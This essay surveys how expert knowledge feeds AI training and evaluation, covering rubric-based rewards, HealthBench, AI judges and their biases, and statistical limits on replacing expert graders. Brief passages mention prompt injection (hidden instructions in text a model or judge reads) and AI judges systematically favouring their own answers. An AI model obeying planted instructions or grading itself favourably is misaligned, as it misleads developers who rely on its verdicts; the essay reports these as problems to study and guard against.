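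Besides simulated software, an environment needs someone to decide what counts as good work in it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a test that has 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files, and a training environment needs the same components. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Under US rules, up to $250,000 of the profit is tax-free if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly found that both dates qualify, but it did not warn her that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. The client had not asked about a deadline, so it took someone who knows tax work to see that a good answer would mention it.

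A rubric lists such expectations as criteria for scoring an answer. On Katya's first project, contractors wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into training rewards. An AI judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

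reward = Σ (w × c) / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer key is a rubric with one criterion. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question, as it does with automatically checked answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 milliequivalents (mEq), for a full correction. The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table applies the paper's rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq without explaining why, and answer B recommends the full 780 mEq.

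| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the safer dose | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Says what the test results mean | 0.3 | no | no |
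| Mentions the danger of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | no |
| Total weight earned | 5.3 possible | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Answer A's reward is 3.4/5.3, or 0.64. Answer B still gets half of that, 0.32, even though it recommends about five times the safe starting dose. A simple check of the dose would give it zero. Partial credit helps a model that rarely gets everything right, but fixed weights can also reward a dangerous answer for its correct arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a variant without fixed weights. In this variant, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

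Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. A lucky guess earned full marks under *DeepSeek-R1*'s answer key, whereas a rubric can deduct points for faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that do this and reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

### HealthBench and the value of expert rubrics

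HealthBench, released by Arora and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, is the main source of expert rubrics for this research. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria covering seven themes and five aspects of quality, including accuracy and completeness. The leading models' average score doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They were also unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

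Once physicians have written these criteria, others can reuse them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of them to score 3,474 AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. An AI judge applied the criteria, and scoring a system the physicians had never seen required no new rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, then tested it on HealthBench. It scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's ratings without a rubric. A similar experiment in science raised scores on the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond by 7 percent, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

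In both experiments, models had written the rubrics from reference answers. To find out what experts contribute, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, no guidance | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
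| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without help scored 8.1 points higher than unguided ratings, and the physicians' rubrics scored another 2.8 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting the judgment into specific criteria, which a model can do. Rubrics written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached 34.2 percent without reference answers, though with slightly more training data. The last two rows of the table are probably a tie. What seems to be the last row's method scored 37.2 percent in another of the paper's experiments, so differences of about a point mean little.

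The poor result for imitation is surprising because the answers came from experts. One explanation is that physicians' answers leave out much of what physicians put in rubrics. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* that HealthBench's rubrics scored physicians' own answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60 percent of the time. Experts' time may therefore be better spent writing lists of criteria than writing answers, at least for this test, which itself consists of such lists.

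### How well models write rubrics

The results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models could soon do without expert rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had annotators write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. AI judges then had to pick the answer in each pair that people preferred.

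| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, human rubrics raised accuracy by about 26 points compared with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. More computation did not help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent when it wrote 32 rubrics per request instead of 4.

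The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the request left unstated. One user asked how much 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3 percent and calculated correctly. The gap between human and model rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better or the reasoning was hard to follow.

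Medicine shows a similar pattern. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models capture the general intent of physicians' rubrics but miss their finer clinical detail. To measure how much this matters for a strong model, Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions until each met every criterion in an AI-written rubric. They then checked how many of the physicians' previously unmet criteria the edited answers satisfied. The net gain was 11 percent of those criteria with rubrics by Claude Opus 5, and was not reliably above zero with rubrics by two other models.

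The AI-written rubrics were much better at detecting bad answers. When the model edited its answers to fail these rubrics, the answers also stopped meeting 55 to 70 percent of the physicians' criteria they had met before. A developer could therefore use such a rubric to notice that a model has become worse, but not rely on it to make a strong model better.

This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues, whose model improved a great deal with AI-written rubrics. The results may differ because the models do. A small model still has to learn basics that any competent rubric includes. GPT-5.6 Terra already gets most of these right, so it mainly has to improve on details, where rubrics differ. Consistent with this, the two kinds of rubric were more alike in the criteria that the original answers met than in those they failed. If that explanation is right, experts matter most for improving the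 strongest models. But answers edited to meet the physicians' rubrics also hardly gained on the AI-written ones, so the disagreement may partly come from both rubrics being incomplete rather than from the models' mistakes.

### What experts add to a draft

Experts increasingly start from a model's draft. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them. Mathematicians then revised them repeatedly to match their own grading standards, including penalties for circular reasoning that a superficial check would miss. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) uses a simpler procedure, in which three medical experts vote on each proposed criterion and keep it only if at least two agree. Their comments correct its wording, limit its scope or add unusual cases.

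*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reduced the experts' role further. Finance professionals wrote general guidance on evidence, calculation and scoring, and screened a bank of 200 typical tasks that models had drafted. For each new question, one model researches the correct values and writes a rubric, and a model from another company reopens every source and repeats every calculation. A person steps in only when this process fails.

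Three analysts compared the resulting rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the AI-written rubrics overall. On one finance test, the system's rubrics contained 61 percent of the experts' criteria with the same expected values, compared with 33 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in a single step. The models' reviews contributed more than the task bank: removing the reviews lowered the 61 percent to 42, and removing the task bank lowered it to 56.

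This is the best evidence that a few experts can replace many. However, the analysts worked for the organisation behind the system, finance questions often have values that a model can look up, and nobody tested the rubrics as training rewards. Experts also still wrote the general guidance.

Environments seem harder to automate. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human expertise and warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop". Trajectory Labs makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing the attacks requires specialists in breaking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire.

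### Will developers keep needing experts?

In a Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson considers a future in which AI systems do most AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. He gives two reasons why a shortage of expert data would slow this process.

The argument starts with a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. Below the ceiling, developers can improve their data by filtering text, recording experts or turning real software into exercises. Above it, AI systems have to produce better data than any they have seen, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. That takes more compute, but Davidson argues that it is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

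Davidson's second argument is that new techniques lack a written record for models to learn from. Models learn about the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, not just the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the next model may be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers can make up for the missing material by having models write a large and varied body of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples.

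Davidson argues that both problems slow every step by about the same factor, so each step can still be faster than the one before. The table shows the effect on successive steps that would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months.

| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
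| The delay factor grows by half each time | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Progress is slower in the second row but still accelerates, and in the third it no longer does. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the delay factor staying roughly constant. That is plausible for mathematics and software, where programs can check answers at any level of difficulty. It is less certain for work that needs a rubric, because models are weakest at writing the criteria that a strong model has not yet met. Davidson also points out that data in many fields is already close to the human ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

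Model-written text usually works better when mixed with human writing, which supports the idea of a paradigm tax. The evidence also suggests a way to deal with this tax, since varied rewrites can make a short record more useful.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects longer delays. In the Transformer article, which appeared before Davidson's essay, Reed argues that much of what AI research requires exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use it. These delays could add several years to the process.

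Davidson partly answers this by pointing out that 1,000 people in an occupation could produce over 300 years of recorded experience by recording their work for four months. But Reed's main concern is the repeated attempts, which more cameras would not speed up, and McIntyre adds that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. The TSMC example is weaker as an objection to Davidson's scenario, because improving AI software doesn't require making chips. An AI company also employs the researchers whose skills it wants to copy, so it can watch where its models fail and ask them for help.

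The main disagreement is about how soon models will learn from as few examples as people do. If they do, a few experts with messy records could be enough to teach them a whole profession. People show that such learning is possible, but no one has yet built a system that does it across professional work. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about current methods, since Davidson also thinks that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

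### What the rising spending means

Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Mercor's sales fit that claim, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company now hopes to sell to Chinese developers. But Foody and McIntyre both sell expert data, and rising sales show only that buyers think the data is worth its price. A developer may buy rubrics because they are cheaper than the alternatives, then stop buying them once a model can write them.

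If experts in general were becoming irreplaceable, their pay and bargaining power should be rising, but the available signs are mixed at best. Katya's project ended without warning, and she accepted the next one on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before it began. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 56 percent by 2030, partly because its mix of business will change. Contractors could still earn more in total, but Mercor does not seem to expect their share of what customers pay to grow.

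Expert data also costs little compared with computing power. Even at $3 billion a year, Mercor's total sales would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute in late 2026. An input that accounts for little spending can still be a bottleneck if money can't quickly buy more of it. That is much truer of the specialists in attacking AI systems whom McIntyre describes than of copywriters.

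The shortage has therefore shifted from labels to more skilled work. Developers need fewer people to supply individual answers and more people who can choose realistic tasks, notice what an answer leaves out and correct a model's criteria. The shortage persists for the rarest specialists, but in more common professions models already draft much of the material, and experts are most valuable where the strongest models still fall short.

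## AI judges in place of expert graders: accuracy and a statistical limit

Physicians can write a rubric once, but someone then has to apply it to every answer from every new model. Experts are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers each time, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Errors matter more in this grading than in AI feedback for training, because a judge's average error directly shifts the scores that developers use to compare models.

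### How AI judges work and why they spread

A program writes a prompt containing the question, the answer and grading instructions, sometimes with a rubric. The judge usually explains its assessment and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that the program can read. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three versions:

- Pairwise comparison: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie.
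- Single-answer grading: the judge gives one answer a score, for example out of 10.
- Reference-guided grading: the judge also receives a correct answer to compare with.

Comparing models' answers in pairs reveals small differences, but the number of possible model pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 models to 4,950 with 100. Scoring each answer separately requires only one judgment per answer, but the scores change more than comparison results do when developers switch to a new judge.

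Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation. With ties excluded, GPT-4's judgment matched a person's 85 percent of the time, and two people's judgments matched 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. When GPT-4's judgment differed from a person's, that person called it reasonable 75 percent of the time.

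Agreement depended heavily on how much the models GPT-4 was comparing differed in quality. It was close to 100 percent when one model was much better and about 70 percent when they were evenly matched, which is the case a developer faces when choosing between two strong models.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges and reports that such judges have since become the dominant way to evaluate language models. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time, and even the models of early 2026 did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Agreement is probably limited by how often people disagree with each other. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the judges scored between 65 and 96 percent, and the newest models were mostly near the top. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge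 that often agrees with people may still be poor at spotting mistakes.

Norman and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because the percentages exclude them and kappa seems to include them.

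### Judges that gather evidence

An ordinary AI judge reads only its prompt. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the judge can't tell from the report whether the program now works. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that can check such claims before giving a verdict. These judges run a check, add the result to their notes, and then either run another check or give a verdict. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose the next check based on what they have found.

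The tools AI judges use most often run code or search the web or stored documents. CodeVisionary, for example, runs the program it is judging, analyses its source code, tries its user interface and looks up documentation. Other systems split a solution into separate claims and check each one, or have several models criticise each other's verdicts.

You et al. compared such judges with ordinary ones trained to reason before answering. The table shows some of the judges' accuracy scores, in percent, on three collections of answer pairs. All the judges use small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

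| Judge | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | several checkers | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | chooses tools | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Think-RM | reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

Tools alone therefore do not make a judge accurate. But these tests use finished answers, which the judge can often assess from the text alone, so they provide little evidence about cases where the judge has to open a file or run a program to find the error. Extra checks also take time and money and can go wrong in new ways. A web page may contain hidden instructions for the judge, and a misread test result can make a wrong verdict look well supported.

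### Preference for their own answers

Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers but had too little data to be sure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eight recent models and 620 medical questions from practising US physicians. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight anonymous answers from best to worst. To separate bias from quality, the team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

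All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the average bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that comparison. Removing the rubric did not reduce the bias. A model's idea of a good answer may influence both how it writes and how it grades, in which case hiding the names can't help much.

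Physicians had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't show which judge's ranking was closest to an expert's. It does show that a model's rank can depend on which judge a developer picks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour related models even when they grade with a rubric, so a judge from the same company as the model is not a safe alternative.

### Sensitivity to order and length

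Judges can have the same position bias as AI raters, but its size varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this bias, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, including the biased ones.

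The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries, swapping the order gave inconsistent results in 908 cases. In 87 percent of those, the model chose whichever summary came second both times.

If an AI judge's verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped, that is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges picked the correct JudgeBench answer 60 to 69 percent of the time when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, and 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, when it changed.

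Studies disagree on whether AI judges favor longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words, and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in their 21 judges, but Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher. That result isn't clear evidence of bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria.

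### Blindness to missing material

An AI judge cannot detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had found did not give enough information. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

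Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of up to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. A better model did not make up for missing source material, since the best judge scored 0.587 without it and the worst scored 0.775 with it.

Feedback from a judge that has not seen the task can make a model's answers worse. In a test of following instructions, a model's answers met 84 percent of the requirements at first, but only 70 percent after it revised them using such feedback. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84 to 87 percent. The drop was nearly as large when the judge had the user's request, as most real judges do, but not the detailed requirements.

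### Correcting a judge with expert labels

A developer doesn't need to find the cause of every bias to correct a model's average score. Experts can grade a small random sample of the answers, and the developer can measure how far the judge's grades differ from theirs. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Let s be an expert's grade and j the judge's, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

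estimate = (1/N) × Σ j + (1/n) × Σ (s − j)

The first sum covers N answers with only the judge's grade, and the second covers n answers with both grades. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The judge then passes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of answers, which understates the model's accuracy by 12 points. On the shared sample, the experts' average will be about 12 points above the judge's, and adding this difference to 68 percent gives about 80 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is correct on average for samples of any size.

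But it can be noisier than the expert grades alone. The difference s − j is 1 for the 16 percent of answers that the judge wrongly fails, −1 for the 4 percent that it wrongly passes, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.12², or 0.186. The variance of the expert grades is only 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so using the judge makes the estimate worse in this example.

Giving the judge less weight solves this:

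estimate = expert average on n + w × (judge average on N − judge average on n)

This formula is the same as the first when w = 1 and ignores the judge when w = 0. The part in brackets corrects for chance differences between the experts' sample and the other answers. If the judge passes 70 percent of the sample but 68 percent of the other answers, the sample was probably slightly easier, and the estimate should be slightly lower than the experts' average.

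When N is very large, the judge's average on those answers is almost exact, and the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (V(s) − 2w × C + w² × V(j)) / n

V(s) and V(j) are the variances of the two sets of grades, and C is their covariance. The variance is lowest when w = C/V(j). Substituting this gives:

variance = V(s) × (1 − r²) / n, where r² = C² / (V(s) × V(j))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades. Without the judge, the variance is V(s)/n, so reaching the same precision would take 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert labels.

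In the example, 64 percent of answers pass with both the expert and the judge. C is therefore 0.64 − 0.80 × 0.68, or 0.096, and V(j) is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. That makes r² about 0.26 and the best weight 0.44. A task that would take 1,000 expert labels without the judge still takes about 735, even if the judge grades millions of answers. The table shows the results for other judges, again assuming that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

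| Judge's accuracy | r² | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.11 | 891 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 735 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 468 |
| 95% | 0.73 | 268 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 61 |

An AI judge that usually agrees with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of expert grading needed. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

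### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method using only these two sets of grades can do better than the weighted formula. They also showed that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the new model it is evaluating. In that case, the judge can cut the number of expert labels by at most half.

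Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge gives 20 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge catches all 20 of the model's errors and wrongly fails 20 correct answers, so only half of the 40 answers it fails are wrong. Then r² is 0.49, and the developer still needs 510 of every 1,000 expert labels. A less favorable pattern of mistakes saves fewer labels, as in the example above, where the developer needs 735.

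An AI judge saves even fewer labels if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a judge grades true-or-false questions by comparing the model's answers with its own, and the model is right whenever the judge is right. The judge then marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct, because it gave the same answers itself. Dorner and colleagues show that at least 889 of every 1,000 labels are still needed in that case.

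Without correction, the judge would also rank such models in reverse order. If the judge is right on 80 percent of questions, a model that is right on 85 percent agrees with it on 95 percent, because both are right on 80 percent and both are wrong on 15 percent. A better model that is right on 90 percent agrees with the judge on only 90 percent, so it gets a lower score.

Measured savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts saved less than half the labels in nearly every case, except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of verdicts increased the savings somewhat, but they stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. The models in these experiments are from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and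 the theorem depends on their relative accuracy.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model, which is often false for tasks where checking is easier than solving. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for better judges. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce 1,000 labels to 250 at best, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce them to 50.

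Tools, references and source documents can all give a judge this advantage. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 attempts at grading mathematics problems, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference. The gain from source documents can be estimated using a proof by Dorner and colleagues that r² is at most twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. With the best judge without sources in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, at least 826 of every 1,000 expert labels would still be needed. With the worst judge that had sources, the minimum drops to 450, though the real number would probably be higher.

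A reference works best when there is one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the news article removed 82 percent of the precision the judge had gained from the article. A good summary can differ from the reference, and the judge seems to have treated some of those differences as errors. Experts may also have to write the references, although they can reuse them for later models.

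The theorem also assumes that experts grade a random sample. Selecting the sample deliberately can reduce the number of labels needed much further, at least for some questions. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses how a developer can tell whether an update has made a model worse. Where the old and new versions give the same answer, the update can't have changed the score, so experts need to grade only the answers that differ. If the versions disagree on 5 percent of questions, this takes about a twentieth of the labels. A judge can help select the most suspicious disagreements, and a bad judge wastes labels without invalidating the result. But the method compares two versions and doesn't measure how good either one is, and it is harder to apply to essays or advice, where two answers are rarely identical. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026)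 extends the correction to ranking models when earlier results determine which pair people compare next.

A third way is to use knowledge of the judge's error rates. If h is the share of right answers that the judge passes and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes, then:

model's accuracy = (share passed − f) / (h − f)

With the figures from the example, this is (0.68 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 80 percent. A developer who knew h and f exactly would need no new expert labels. But the rates can change from one model to the next, especially if the judge scores some models' style more highly. If f has risen to 0.30 and the developer still assumes 0.20, the estimate is 3 points too high.

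Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use ranges for the judge's error rates instead of exact values. Their method finds the model accuracy and judge error rates that best explain all the grades, while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This allows some bias in exchange for less noise, so the theorem, which covers only unbiased methods, does not apply. The gains were modest. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9 percent, or up to about 30 percent when the method grouped answers by the judge's confidence. One likely reason is that the ranges came from the same small set of human labels, so they added no outside information. Reliable ranges from another source could help more.

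### The expert work that remains

If a model is right 80 percent of the time, measuring its accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,100 expert grades. At five minutes each, that is about 510 hours. An AI judge that is also right 80 percent of the time reduces the experts' time to about 380 hours, and one that is right 95 percent of the time reduces it to about 140.

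How often experts must repeat this work depends on the task. A multiple-choice exam needs only one answer key, but in open-ended work each new model produces new answers. The judge may be biased towards these differently, so the developer needs a new sample of expert grades. The shortage of expert graders has therefore persisted for open-ended work in which judges are no more reliable than the models they grade.

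## Comparing models with experts on questions of judgment

Expert grades are worth paying for only if experts still judge better than the models they grade, and if their grades are similar to one another's. Researchers have begun to test both conditions on work that no program can check. A model may fall short on such a test because it lacks a skill that experts have, or because the experts have no common standard and no answer could satisfy them all. Measuring how well experts agree helps to tell these cases apart.

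### METR's tests of judgment

Models have improved very quickly on tasks where a program can check the result, and METR has found exponential growth in the length of task they can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also gave models tasks that call for judgment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't define "useful" or "the bar", and both statements could be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough to run.

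The graders design evaluations for a living, and they know which ideas METR has already tried and what it wants to measure next. A model without that background could propose a sensible test that METR has no use for, so some of the gap may reflect missing context rather than poor judgment.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had already used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

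METR (2026) was most confident in its conclusions about work that can be checked. It called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of Mythos 5.2's result in a limited version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was less sure of this.

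### Rating philosophical arguments

LMCA covers questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts can grade arguments on such questions even though they can't mark the conclusions right or wrong. Each item has a short position and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the point it attacks is, how well the attack succeeds and how clear the critique is, and then give an overall score.

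One position is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes, which is an ordinary fact. Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A second critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

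Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the team could compare the other experts' and the models' ratings with her first ratings. The table shows the average difference, weighted across the separate qualities. GPT-5 was the best model tested.

| Second expert | Critiques rated by both | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
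| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's difference was 28 to 50 percent larger than the second expert's, so the experts shared a standard that the model had not fully learned. However, these experts work together, and philosophers from other traditions might agree with them less.

Discussion brought the experts' ratings closer together. Four to six experts independently rated critiques from a set of 52, then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their differences. Their instructions were to change a rating only if the arguments gave them a reason, not just because others disagreed. Their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the person, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The final figures slightly understate the experts' differences, because the average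 includes each person's own ratings.

Most of the large disagreements had come from experts reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail in a critique. Three remained large after the meetings. In one, the experts still found each other's interpretations implausible. In another, they differed on how compelling a thought experiment was, and in the third, on whether the position had already allowed for the objection. Experts with opposite views of one critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which supports grading arguments without deciding whether their conclusions are right.

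Experts also change their minds without any discussion. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. She then rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and the difference fell to 0.077. She could consult AI ratings while rechecking, but felt they helped much less than the second look itself. The quality of the expert standard affected the model's results too. GPT-5 differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.206 and from the group's final average by 0.169.

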